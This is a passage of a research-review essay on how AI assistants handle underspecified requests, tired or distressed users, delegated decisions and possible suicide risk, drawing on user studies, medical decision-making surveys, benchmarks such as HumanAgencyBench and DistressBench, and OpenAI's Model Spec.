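Each of the 180 participants considered three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a night in New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. Half of the participants first answered two questions, each with two options, about their preferences in two of the three parts.

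The researchers assembled each answer of about 200 words from paragraphs they had prepared in advance so that they could plant errors. Each participant got three answers, one correct and two that each broke one requirement. All the answers matched the preferences the participant had just given. In the smart-lock task, for example, a participant who wanted to install the lock themselves would get a plan for doing so, but the bracket might arrive a week too late.

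| Outcome | Direct answer | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers whose error the participant named | 38% | 30% |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. People reviewed correct answers faster after questions (53.3 seconds compared with 75.5), so they were not only spending less time on errors. They reported less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

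The effect was strongest in the parts of the answer that covered topics the assistant had asked about. When the error was in one of those parts, participants accepted 60 percent of the faulty answers and named the error in 23 percent. When it was in the part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43 percent and named the error in 37 percent. The latter results are close to those for people who had answered no questions, which suggests that participants became less careful mainly about the topics already discussed.

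Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations, which the experiment can't separate. One, based on grounding, is that answering a question and seeing the answer used may make that part of the task feel settled. The other is that a paragraph that follows the user's own choice may look well considered and so get less attention. People may also have read faster because the questions had made the options familiar.

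Some of the extra acceptance after questions came from recommendations that suited participants better. Direct answers relied on random guesses about preferences left open, so they more often recommended something the participant didn't want. Participants asked for a change because of a preference after 19 percent of direct answers, compared with 11 percent of answers that followed questions. Some people who rejected a faulty direct answer may therefore have disliked the recommendation without noticing the fault, so the gap between 39 and 52 percent probably overstates the loss of vigilance.

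Even so, the results suggest that an unnecessary question can do more harm than wasting a little time. The researchers set the number of errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors questions prevent in practice. But if people accept 39 percent of faulty answers given directly and 52 percent of those given after questions, the questions must prevent a quarter of the faulty answers just to keep the number accepted from rising. A question about the strength of a syrup probably prevents more than enough errors, because a wrong strength makes the whole dose wrong. A question about the tone of an email prevents only an error that the worker would have seen in the draft, and may make them less likely to notice that the email has the wrong date.

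The experiment doesn't show that stated assumptions work better, because the assistant's direct answers didn't state which preferences it had assumed. Participants also didn't have to live with their choices. They were paid volunteers in ordinary circumstances, and only 17 percent agreed that answering the questions took much extra effort. Exhausted people might respond differently. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant could check its own answer more carefully on the topics it has asked about, which would require nothing from the user.

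### What deep research agents do with vague requests

Stating assumptions matters more when an assistant works alone for a long time before the user sees anything. One such assistant is a *deep research agent*, which searches the web over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) took questions from standard test sets, removed details or made them vague, and gave the questions to three of these agents. They chose what to remove by studying the logs of three junior researchers who had reworded their questions after unsatisfactory answers. In 176 cases, the final wording added something new. The first version of these questions most often lacked the scope, such as the period or population (45 percent), followed by precise terms (37 percent) and preferences (33 percent).

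The researchers then classified each reply by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing that details were missing. The table gives the results for questions with all the details removed at once, on two of the three test sets.

| Agent | Test set | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
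| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

The agents usually made assumptions without stating them, and their answers got worse. On ResearchQA, scores for meeting the original request fell by 60 to 65 percent. On the other two test sets, the researchers checked DR Tulu's and GPT-5.4's citations and found no significant change in how often the sources supported the claims. One ResearchQA question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of tonsils, the answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A frightened parent whose child had just had the operation could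 receive a report like that, check that the sources were real, and not realise that most of it concerned a different emergency.

In three of the four ways of removing details, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that didn't notice anything was missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice a gap when it is serious and overlook it when the likely meaning is easy to guess. That seems plausible, since the agents weren't randomly assigned to state assumptions. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can correct it in the next message. Still, the finding shows that a stated assumption can be a poor guess. An agent that recognises a serious gap before a long search would often do better to ask.

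### When the user doesn't read the assumption

A stated assumption protects users only if they read it, understand it and have something to compare it with. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one answer that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own source. Six identified the broken requirement, which they could find by comparing the answer with their instructions. Only one identified the factual error, which required checking the source. An assistant that assumes something about a medicine should therefore name what is printed on the bottle, not an ingredient or a conversion the parent would have to look up.

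Noticing that something is slightly off may not be enough to make users correct it either. In the main experiment, people left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24 percent of the time when they later said they had noticed the specific error, and 90 percent of the time when they said they had only suspected a problem. A stated assumption might turn a vague suspicion into a definite objection, because the user can see exactly what could be wrong. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment saw a stated assumption.

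Stating the assumption in the first person may also help. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), cited by Zheng and colleagues, people relied less on an assistant's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...". A tired worker may be more likely to check an assumption written as "I wasn't sure how long you'll be off, so I wrote this for today" than one in a note headed "Assumptions".

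The assistant should also put the note where the user will see it. In another of OpenAI's examples, the assistant translates code and states in a comment on the first line where it expects the code to run. For the email, the draft itself can show the assumption, because anyone who reads "I won't be in today" will see that it says today. If the assistant has made six assumptions, it should state the one or two that would do the most harm if wrong, since an exhausted user is unlikely to read all six carefully.

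### When the step can't be undone

This approach depends on the user having time to object. They have that time if the assistant drafts the sick-day email instead of sending it. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that can make phone calls but can't determine whom to call. Asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can cause less trouble than calling the wrong person.

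OpenAI's rules are less clear about the worker's email. If a request logically requires an action, the assistant should say what it will do but need not wait for approval, and "tell my boss" arguably requires sending the email. But OpenAI also says that sending an email is hard to reverse and calls for extra care. When the assistant asks for confirmation of a sensitive or irreversible action, it should state what it will send and to whom.

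A tired user may approve such a request without reading it, so it is better to make the step reversible if possible. Unless the shift is about to start, the assistant could schedule the email for ten minutes later and tell the worker how to cancel it.

The fever dose can't be made reversible. If the assistant states an assumed strength, the parent can skip that sentence and read only the number of millilitres, whereas asking for the strength makes the parent look at the bottle before getting a dose. This is the strongest reason to ask before an irreversible step, even when the user is exhausted. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that the parent may check the dose less carefully after being asked, so the assistant should still repeat the strength next to the dose.

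### When there are too many branches

Branched answers work when there is one gap and a few clear possibilities. Each additional gap multiplies the number of branches. If the sick-day email could be formal or friendly, give a reason or not, and cover a day or a week, a full set of branches would contain eight emails. The worker would have to compare them, and exhaustion makes choosing harder.

Answering several interpretations of a question can also crowd out the answer the user needs. When Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a worm-trapping fungus in a question with "a fungus", one agent discussed two interpretations, including structures in mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. This is a single example, and in another case a vaguer question led to a higher score.

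A branch is easiest to use when the user can see at a glance whether it applies. For example, "If you're off for more than today, change 'today' to 'this week'" adds only one line. When the possible readings differ more, the assistant should answer the most likely one and briefly mention the others, or ask which one the user means.

### The missing experiment

Searches of recent computing preprints found no experiment that varied both how an assistant handled missing information and how distressed or tired its users were. The medical and psychological literature may contain one. The closest match is the image-description study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, where people could stop answering whenever they liked. But the study relied on participants' natural impatience, not on tiredness or distress, and its bonus for good results may have kept some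 of them answering. Sundelin and colleagues assigned people to a night without sleep, but tested them without an assistant.

A direct test could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning people to sleep normally or stay awake, and then to an assistant that asks first, guesses silently or states its guess. Some of the guesses would be wrong, and researchers would mainly measure how many of the wrong guesses people corrected before acting. The test would need to be large because learning whether exhaustion changes the effect of asking requires comparing two differences between groups. This takes about four times as many people as measuring a single difference with the same precision. Matching the precision of Zheng and colleagues' 180-person comparison would take about 720 people, half of them awake all night.

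Distress would be harder to study than sleep loss. Researchers can briefly frighten volunteers with a film, but they can't ethically cause the kind of distress a parent feels with a sick child at 4 a.m. They could instead vary an assistant's replies to people who are already distressed and have agreed to take part, using low-risk tasks such as the sick-day email, where a wrong guess is easy to correct.

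## Choosing on behalf of a user who is too tired to choose

Stating an assumption protects a user less when the assistant is making a choice for them than when it is guessing a fact. If the assistant assumes the wrong strength of a liquid medicine, the user can find the mistake by checking the label. If it chooses which of two jobs the user should take, the user can check that choice only against their own preference, which an exhausted user may not have formed yet.

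Most requests involve both facts and choices. In the sick-day email, the boss's name is a fact, while the greeting and whether to give a reason are choices. Hardly anyone would mind if an assistant picked the greeting. A choice belongs to the user when it depends on their values and they have to live with the result, such as whether to tell a boss about an illness.

People who decide for very ill relatives seem to draw a similar line. In *An empirical study of surrogates' preferred level of control*, Johnson, Bautista and colleagues (2010) surveyed 230 people making decisions for patients on ventilators. Respondents wanted much more control over whether to stop life support than over which antibiotic to use. Choosing an antibiotic also takes judgement, but mostly the kind that medical training provides.

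Sometimes the user has already made the choice, and the assistant only has to find out what it was. Similarly, a daughter who knows that her father would refuse a ventilator can tell the doctor this instead of having to decide for him, and the doctor can recommend treatment that fits. "Did you give a reason last time?" is easier for the worker to answer than "Do you want to give a reason?", and an assistant that can read the worker's sent email can check without asking.

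### "Just pick for me"

People often hand over choices, and tiredness is a good reason to do so. "Just pick for me" is valid delegation if the user knows roughly what the assistant might pick, could live with any of the likely results and can take the choice back. A request to pick dinner easily meets these conditions. A sleepless night also seems to make people worse at finding the best option without changing their tastes, so a tired user who delegates dinner may get a meal they like better than one they would have picked themselves.

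A user who says "just pick" about whether to leave a partner may only mean that they can't bear to think about it any longer. It is a warning sign if they haven't looked at the options, or if they wanted to decide for themselves an hour ago. An assistant can't read such signs reliably, but it only needs to try when the stakes are high, and it should first check when the decision is due. If a widower has until Friday to choose between two pension options and writes "just pick" on Tuesday night, the assistant can put the options side by side and suggest that he decide on Thursday.

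Surveys give some idea of what people want to delegate when they are not under pressure. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked each of 289 American adults about nine tasks an AI agent might do. Participants were more willing to hand over communication and travel than health or work. Those open to some automation also described how the agent should do the task. In 48.0 percent of these answers they wanted it to act or produce the result itself, and in 66.2 percent they wanted help or suggestions (an answer could count as both). They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide in only 8.8 percent. Wheeler and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people often want the final say. That may be true, since people may not mention a right they take for granted, but the 8.8 percent is weak evidence for it.

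### How many patients and relatives want to decide

Medicine has better evidence, much of it from the Control Preferences Scale. Patients choose among five roles, from deciding with little or no input from the doctor to having the doctor decide with little or no input from them. Researchers usually combine these into three: making the decision, sharing it or leaving it to the doctor.

*Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh and colleagues, 2010) pooled six North American studies that used the scale. *Association of Actual and Preferred Decision Roles With Patient-Reported Quality of Care* (Kehl, Landrum and colleagues, 2015) surveyed Americans a few months after a diagnosis of lung or bowel cancer. The table also includes results from *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, a kidney transplant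 trial (*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*), and Johnson and colleagues' question about life support.

| Group | Decide themselves | Share the decision | Leave it to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,276 cancer patients, US and Canada | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| 5,315 lung or bowel cancer patients, US | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 200 advanced cancer patients, Jordan | 24.5% | 35% | 40.5% |
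| 71 kidney transplant patients | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| 230 relatives deciding about life support | 55% | 40% | 5% |

The share of patients who would leave the decision to the doctor ranges from 5 to 40.5 percent, so an assistant can't infer what its user wants from any single figure. People who are not seriously ill also differ. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* cites a German study of 3,312 people over 64, recruited at routine check-ups, in which 24 percent preferred a passive role.

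Whether people say they want less control as they become sicker depends on how researchers ask. In a questionnaire developed in the United States in the 1980s, most patients wanted less say in decisions as the illness became more severe. Doctors who answered as patients showed the same decline, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the main explanation. In *Patient engagement in decision making and associated factors among outpatients*, 69.5 percent of 406 Ethiopian patients with chronic diseases agreed they would want their doctor to take greater control as their illness worsened. The other 30.5 percent disagreed, so assuming that every patient wants this would overrule a large minority.

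Comparisons between patients at different stages are less clear. Among the 1,236 patients whose tumour stage Singh and colleagues knew, 36 percent of those with more advanced tumours wanted a passive role, compared with 33 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. But Keating, Landrum and Arora (2010) found that doctors tended to have more control over decisions about cancer that had spread. They suggest that patients may not want responsibility for choosing treatments that won't cure them. Tumour stage is a poor guide to how ill or tired someone feels, so people may well want less control on their worst days even if Singh and colleagues' comparison doesn't show it.

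Evidence on distress itself is sparse. In *Predicting the preferences for involvement in medical decision making*, a study of patients with mental disorders, those diagnosed with depression were less likely to want to decide alone, though the estimate was very imprecise. They leaned towards sharing the decision rather than handing it over. *Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers* suggests that highly stressed relatives in intensive care may defer to doctors because they feel unqualified. If so, some might want a say once someone explained the options.

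A doctor's recommendation gives a family a starting point while leaving the decision with them. In one study, 169 people who were deciding for critically ill patients watched two videos of a doctor discussing whether to limit life support. The videos differed only in whether the doctor made a recommendation. Fifty-six percent preferred the version with a recommendation, 42 percent preferred the one without, and 2 percent found both equally acceptable. A doctor who always recommends, or never does, will therefore displease many families.

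Getting the wrong role in a decision may do harm. According to *End-of-Life Care Decision-Making in Stroke*, relatives whose role differed from the one they wanted had more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress. More surprisingly, Kehl and colleagues found that patients whose doctors had controlled a decision were less likely to rate their care as excellent than patients who had shared the decision, whichever role they had said they preferred. This counts against the idea that people who want to hand over a decision will be content once someone takes it. It doesn't prove that sharing improves care, because patients who were unhappy with their care may have remembered having less say.

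### The argument for choosing

The argument for choosing on an exhausted user's behalf runs as follows.

1. Choosing is hard for an exhausted user, who is likely to do it worse than usual.
2. The assistant can tell which option the user would pick when rested.
3. The user has asked it to choose.
4. The user can change the choice later.
5. So the assistant should choose.

When the choice is what to have for dinner, each premise is true or nearly true, and a mistake means one mediocre meal. For bigger choices, the weakest premise is that the assistant can tell what the user would pick. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* cites evidence that even patients' representatives, who are often family members, may predict their treatment preferences correctly in only about two thirds of cases. An assistant that has seen a few messages from a tired user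 usually has much less information about that person.

An assistant may also misread the user's state, and even an exhausted user may have made the decision long ago. People disagree about how well someone understands a discussion even when they talk face to face. In *Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Life-Sustaining Treatment Communication*, 87.7 percent of 325 relatives rated their own understanding as good or excellent, while 76.4 percent of 351 doctors rated relatives' understanding as fair or worse. The survey can't show which group was right, but either the relatives or the doctors were often wrong about whether the family could follow the discussion.

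The objection from autonomy is that it matters who makes the choice, as well as how it turns out. Even if the assistant picks the job the user would have picked, the user has not chosen it, and may find it harder to stand by if the job goes badly. The user's consent answers much of this objection, because letting someone else decide is also an exercise of autonomy. Consent is a weaker answer if the user asked only because they were overwhelmed.

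Doctors also answer for their recommendations more directly than assistants do. A family can demand an explanation, and a licensing body can discipline the doctor. A user can sometimes sue the company behind an assistant, but the assistant has no licence to lose, and the company may not know that the conversation took place. One model also talks to a vast number of people, so if it leans slightly towards telling tired users to quit their jobs, it will give that advice far more often than any one careless friend could.

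### Soft paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. *Hard paternalism* allows this even when the choice is fully voluntary. *Soft paternalism* allows it only when the choice may not be voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or in no state to choose. This includes briefly delaying the person to find out whether the choice is voluntary. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If they know the danger and still want to cross, Mill would let them.

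In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg counted fatigue and strong emotion among the things that can make a choice less voluntary, and required a higher degree of voluntariness for choices that are riskier or harder to reverse. By this standard, an assistant should let a tired user order whatever dinner they like, but may ask before helping them give up their home.

Soft paternalism could justify too much interference if every tired person's choices counted as suspect. New parents may be tired for a year, and they still have to make decisions. Ordinary exhaustion falls far short of legal incapacity, so it justifies only small interventions, such as a sentence expressing doubt or a delay that the user can cancel.

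Refusing to choose can be paternalistic too. If a user has freely asked the assistant to choose and it insists that they decide, it is overriding their wishes in order to benefit them. OpenAI says that avoiding paternalism is one reason it prefers instructions that users can override.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) takes a stricter view of important decisions. In its tests, a simulated user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. In early trials, models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. The 25 models tested then scored an average of 39.2 percent for leaving the decision to the user, with developer averages ranging from 59.5 percent for Anthropic's models to 17.8 percent for xAI's. The models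 typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action. They date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may behave differently.

The strict view seems right for the biggest decisions, since an assistant can learn very little about someone's life from a single message. But a hesitant recommendation isn't always a failure, because more than half of the relatives who watched the videos wanted one.

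### A recommendation, a delay or an instruction in advance

*Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions* describes doctors who recommend one option while leaving others open, and doctors who state a plan and go ahead unless the family objects. Stating a plan requires the least effort from an exhausted person, but it only protects someone with the energy to object, and the dialysis patient who "could only nod" would have accepted any plan.

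A recommendation with one alternative takes slightly more effort but makes it obvious that there is a choice: "Make the soup. If you can't face cooking, order a pizza." The assistant should briefly give its reason even to a user who wants it to choose. In the 1980s questionnaire, patients very much wanted information, and how much they wanted was almost unrelated to how much they wanted to decide. The alternative should also be easy to notice. In the survey of doctors and relatives, 93.7 percent of doctors said they offered alternative plans, but only 79.4 percent of relatives said doctors did.

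Postponing suits decisions that are important but not urgent. In *Physician Self-assessment of Shared Decision-making in Simulated Intensive Care Unit Family Meetings*, 33 doctors said they had given the family a recommendation, which for eight of them included meeting again later to decide. Even a short sleep partly reverses the effect of a sleepless night on decisions. But some users will lie awake over an open question, and others will never come back to it. The assistant can help by saving a short note of the options and the deadline.

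Users can also give instructions while they are rested, such as "On bad days, choose my meals and draft my routine emails, but don't send my manager anything after 11 p.m." The assistant can then follow a choice the user has already made. This works best if people's wishes about control are fairly stable. In the kidney transplant trial, 48 percent of patients wanted an active role at the start, and 53 percent of those followed up wanted one later. Individual patients may still have changed their minds in either direction, and the trial didn't measure whether their wishes changed when they were exhausted.

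Few people are likely to write such instructions. *Patient Preferences for Communication with Physicians About End-of-Life Decisions* found that only 23 percent of seriously ill patients had discussed with their doctors whether they wanted resuscitation. Of the rest, 58 percent didn't want to discuss it, and a quarter of that 58 percent would have refused resuscitation. Similarly, an assistant shouldn't take a user's silence as agreement with its defaults.

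It is also unclear how firmly an assistant should hold users to their earlier instructions. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of treatment applies only once the patient has lost the capacity to decide, and an exhausted user almost always still has that capacity. An advance instruction to an assistant should therefore slow the user down but not bind them. While rested, the user could decide how to override it, for example "remind me once, then do what I say".

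### The sick-day email and the resignation letter

If the worker adds "just pick for me", the assistant can make nearly every choice in the sick-day email. It should leave out the reason for the absence, because the worker can add one later but can't take it back once the boss has read it. The assistant need only offer one alternative, such as "If your boss expects a reason, you can add 'I'm unwell.'" Postponing the choice wouldn't help, because the shift starts at eight. An advance instruction would work very well, since the worker could choose a standard email once and never have to think about it while ill.

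Suppose someone types at 3 a.m., "write my resignation letter, cant do this anymore, just pick a last day and send it". The notice period is a fact the assistant may be able to find in the contract, but resigning and setting the last day are choices. The message leaves some doubt about whether the user has decided to resign or just wants relief that night, and the choice of last day may cost them a month's pay.

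The user's approval of the letter wouldn't settle the doubt. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI-written text doesn't by itself give someone control over what the text does. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations and found that some users sent AI-drafted messages to people they were close to and later regretted them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The paper can't show how common this is, because regret was detectable only when users mentioned it to the assistant.

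The assistant should still write the resignation letter. Reading it may show the user whether they want to quit, much as a chatbot helped some of the young adults Liu and Ishfaq interviewed to sort out their thoughts. The letter should be short, give no reasons and leave the last day blank. The assistant might add, "I haven't sent this. If it goes out at nine, your manager will still see it this morning. If you need today off, I can write that email instead."

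That reply combines a short delay with one alternative. Waiting does almost no harm, because the manager is probably asleep, while a resignation can be very hard to take back. The delay would be harder to defend if notice were due before morning. If the user replies, "I decided in March. Send it", there is little reason left to doubt that the choice is voluntary. The assistant should then ask for the last working day, unless the contract settles it, and send the letter.

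## When the missing information is whether the user is safe

In the request for a resignation letter, "cant do this anymore" probably refers to the job, but people also say it about their lives. When an ordinary request contains a phrase like that, an assistant can answer the request as written, treat the user as in danger, or ask.

OpenAI wants its models to respond supportively and put safety first when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user never mentions suicide. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec has two examples of ordinary requests that may signal danger. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy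 and practice, although individual examples may have changed.

### The user who asks for rope

In the first example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses concern for the user's safety and suggests contacting a mental health professional or a crisis helpline. It rejects a reply that offers sympathy and then names some shops.

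A person who can't pay rent could plausibly be moving out and want to tie a mattress to a car, and the literal answer suits that user. But if the user is in danger, answering literally means ignoring the warning at what may be the only moment anyone could notice it. Suicidal crises are often short, so even a delay can protect someone.

OpenAI's approved reply avoids that error, but it gives the person who is moving a helpline and no answer. It also includes no question, so the assistant learns whether the user is in danger only if the user volunteers it. Because the reply never mentions the rope, the user can't tell whether the assistant overlooked the question or declined to answer it.

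The assistant could ask directly: "I'm sorry. Losing your job and not being able to pay rent is a lot at once. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, or you're not sure, you can call or text 988 right now if you're in the US. You can keep talking to me too. I haven't answered about the rope because I want to check that you're safe first." The helpline is in the same message because the user may never reply.

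Nobody knows what share of people who would send this message are in danger. Asking is justified even if the share is small, because a needless question is only briefly awkward for the others, while someone could die if the assistant misses a crisis. Without a limit, the same reasoning could lead an assistant to treat every tired message as an emergency. OpenAI's limit is that an ambiguous statement should come with concerning details about distress or harmful means. The rope request has both, whereas "cant think" in the sick-day email is a much weaker sign.

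### The user who hasn't slept for two nights

The second user hasn't slept for two nights and feels "incredible" and close to universal truths. They want to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots", and ask the assistant to find the cheapest direct flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI approves a reply that acknowledges the user's energy, points out the lack of sleep and possible impulsiveness, and encourages them to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust. It rejects an enthusiastic reply that lists flights.

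These are possible signs of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood in which people often sleep very little without feeling tired. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the company prioritized mania and psychosis because they are relatively common mental health emergencies and tend to be intense and serious. The best cue to degraded capacity is what users say about themselves, but mania makes that unreliable. The sleep-deprived volunteers in Sundelin and colleagues' experiment knew they were doing worse than usual, whereas someone in a manic state may be sure that they have never thought more clearly.

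Searching for flights is harmless, and the user could do it in a minute. The risk comes with the purchase and the journey. Under the 24-hour rule in the United States, travellers can cancel a ticket only if they bought it at least a week before departure, so the user may not get their money back on a ticket for tomorrow. But if the user is merely excited, an assistant that gives the approved reply tells them they may be ill and drops their request without saying so.

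A question about something the user can observe, such as "Have you felt tired at all since you last slept?", is better than "Are you manic?", because people who are manic often don't recognise it. A person who has been up for two nights and feels no tiredness needs to see a doctor soon. The assistant should also say that it hasn't looked for flights yet and suggest sleeping before buying anything. This fits a passage from the new Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, that lets the assistant point out consequences the user has missed but not act on its own guess about what they will eventually choose.

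If a parent writes "up two nights with the baby, cheapest flight to my mum's tomorrow", the assistant should search for flights, because two nights without sleep would not by themselves justify asking whether the parent is safe.

### Whether asking about suicide makes it more likely

Many people fear that a question about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65 percent of research ethics committee members worried that studies of suicide might increase participants' risk.

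In a randomised trial published in 2005, Gould and colleagues tested the fear that asking people about suicide could make them suicidal. They gave 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State a questionnaire that included questions about suicide for only one of two groups. Two days later, both groups answered the suicide questions. Suicidal thoughts since the first questionnaire were about equally common among students who had been asked before (4.7 percent) and those who hadn't (3.9 percent), and chance could easily explain the difference. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had been asked seemed less suicidal than those who hadn't.

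In a 2018 meta-analysis, DeCou and Schumann found no significant harm from assessing people for suicidal thoughts. Another meta-analysis that year, by Blades and colleagues, found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts after research participants were exposed to questions and other material about suicide.

Repeated questions don't seem to do harm either. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* describes a study by Husky and colleagues that asked people about their mood and suicidal thoughts five times a day for a week. The questions didn't increase suicidal thoughts, even in people who had recently attempted suicide. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* reports that, among patients followed for 28 days, these thoughts became slightly less severe over the first two weeks and showed no clear trend over the next two. Although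 there was no harm on average, a few participants gave negative feedback.

People in these studies had usually agreed to take part in research, and no AI assistant asked the questions. Gould's students answered in writing, which is closer to a chat than a psychiatric interview is. Still, repeated questioning of people at high risk has not done harm, so it would be surprising if one typed question did. The evidence is good enough that fear of planting the idea of suicide is a poor reason for an assistant not to ask.

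### What crisis services ask first

In 2007, Joiner and colleagues published standards for the US national suicide helpline (now 988). Counsellors were to ask every caller whether they were thinking of suicide, had thought of it in the past two months, and had ever attempted it. A yes to any of these questions led to a fuller assessment, which included what was keeping the caller alive. The Columbia scale, a widely used screening questionnaire, starts one step earlier, asking whether the person has wished to be dead before asking about thoughts of killing themselves.

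Even people who work on helplines find it hard to ask about suicide. In a study published in 2007, Mishara and colleagues listened to 1,431 calls to American crisis centres and found that helpers didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in about half of them.

Others ask in a way that invites a no. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* analysed 83 occasions on which psychiatrists asked patients about suicidal thoughts. About three quarters of the questions were phrased negatively, along the lines of "You're not thinking of harming yourself?", and patients were more likely to deny suicidal thoughts when asked that way. As with "anything else" in the family doctors' trial, the wording suggests which answer is expected. An assistant should ask "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" rather than "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?", which also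 implies that the assistant would disapprove of a yes.

### Asking about safety and asking about intent

A rule in the Model Spec seems to forbid some of these questions. The Model Spec says the assistant should usually assume good intentions and help when a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out helping. The assistant should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should calculate it, and OpenAI counts asking "do you intend to actually build the bomb?" as a violation.

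The passage doesn't explain why, but such a question can't establish whether the user is safe, because anyone with a bad plan will lie. Everyone else will feel accused. In the worked example's terms, *e*, the chance of a misleading answer, is close to 1 when the user has a bad plan.

An assistant asks whether a user is safe to find out what help they need. A user who says they aren't safe should get more help, so they have a reason to answer honestly, unlike a bomb-maker asked about their intentions. Many users who aren't safe still won't say so, out of shame or fear of what will happen next.

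The two kinds of question overlap in the rope example. If the assistant withholds the answer until the user says they are safe, the user's reply determines whether it complies. A user who wants the rope for a mattress will say they are safe and get the answer, but so will a user who is in danger and lies. The rule appears in a section on illicit behaviour, and self-harm has its own section, so the rule may not formally apply here. But users can lie about their safety just as they can lie about illicit plans.

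OpenAI's approved reply avoids the conflict by declining based on the message alone, but it never helps the person who is moving. The conflict also disappears when the requested help is harmless, because the assistant can give it and ask in the same message. With the rope request, some of the conflict remains. The assistant should weigh the user's answer as evidence rather than help after any denial. "God no, I'm moving out Saturday and need to tie a mattress on the roof" explains the request and makes the innocent reading much likelier. If the user only says "no, just tell me where", the assistant would be right to keep talking about the user's safety.

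Above all, users should never be worse off for telling the truth. If a user admits to being unsafe and the assistant responds with a scripted paragraph and ends the conversation, the user learns to deny it next time. OpenAI's guidance on mental health likewise says that the assistant should never change the subject or end the conversation.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

In October 2026 the TIME article *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. The description fits a study released the same month by Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates AI training data.

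*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they also wrote a list of what a good reply should contain, starting from a language model's draft. A panel of three language models then marked the replies. The panel agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more often than the clinicians agreed with each other.

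The median model met 71.4 percent of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4 percent. Models nearly always avoided moralising and harmful content. They did much worse at calming the situation, where the median was 46.0 percent. Scores barely changed with urgency, from 70.0 percent when the user was planning self-harm to 71.9 percent when the user was acting on it.

The finding closest to TIME's summary is that models missed at least one recommended step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service, in 35.3 percent of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis. The omissions were less serious than that figure suggests. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of those conversations and found that the models offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent and named a crisis line or an emergency service in 77 percent. The models offered no route in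 only 5.5 percent, or about 2 percent of all recognised crises. In another 12.5 percent, they had offered a route earlier but not in the final reply, which was the only reply the panel marked.

Calling models "good at spotting distress", however, may be too generous. Going by the published counts, models met every criterion for recognition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Some of those failures may be matters of taste, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can just show understanding.

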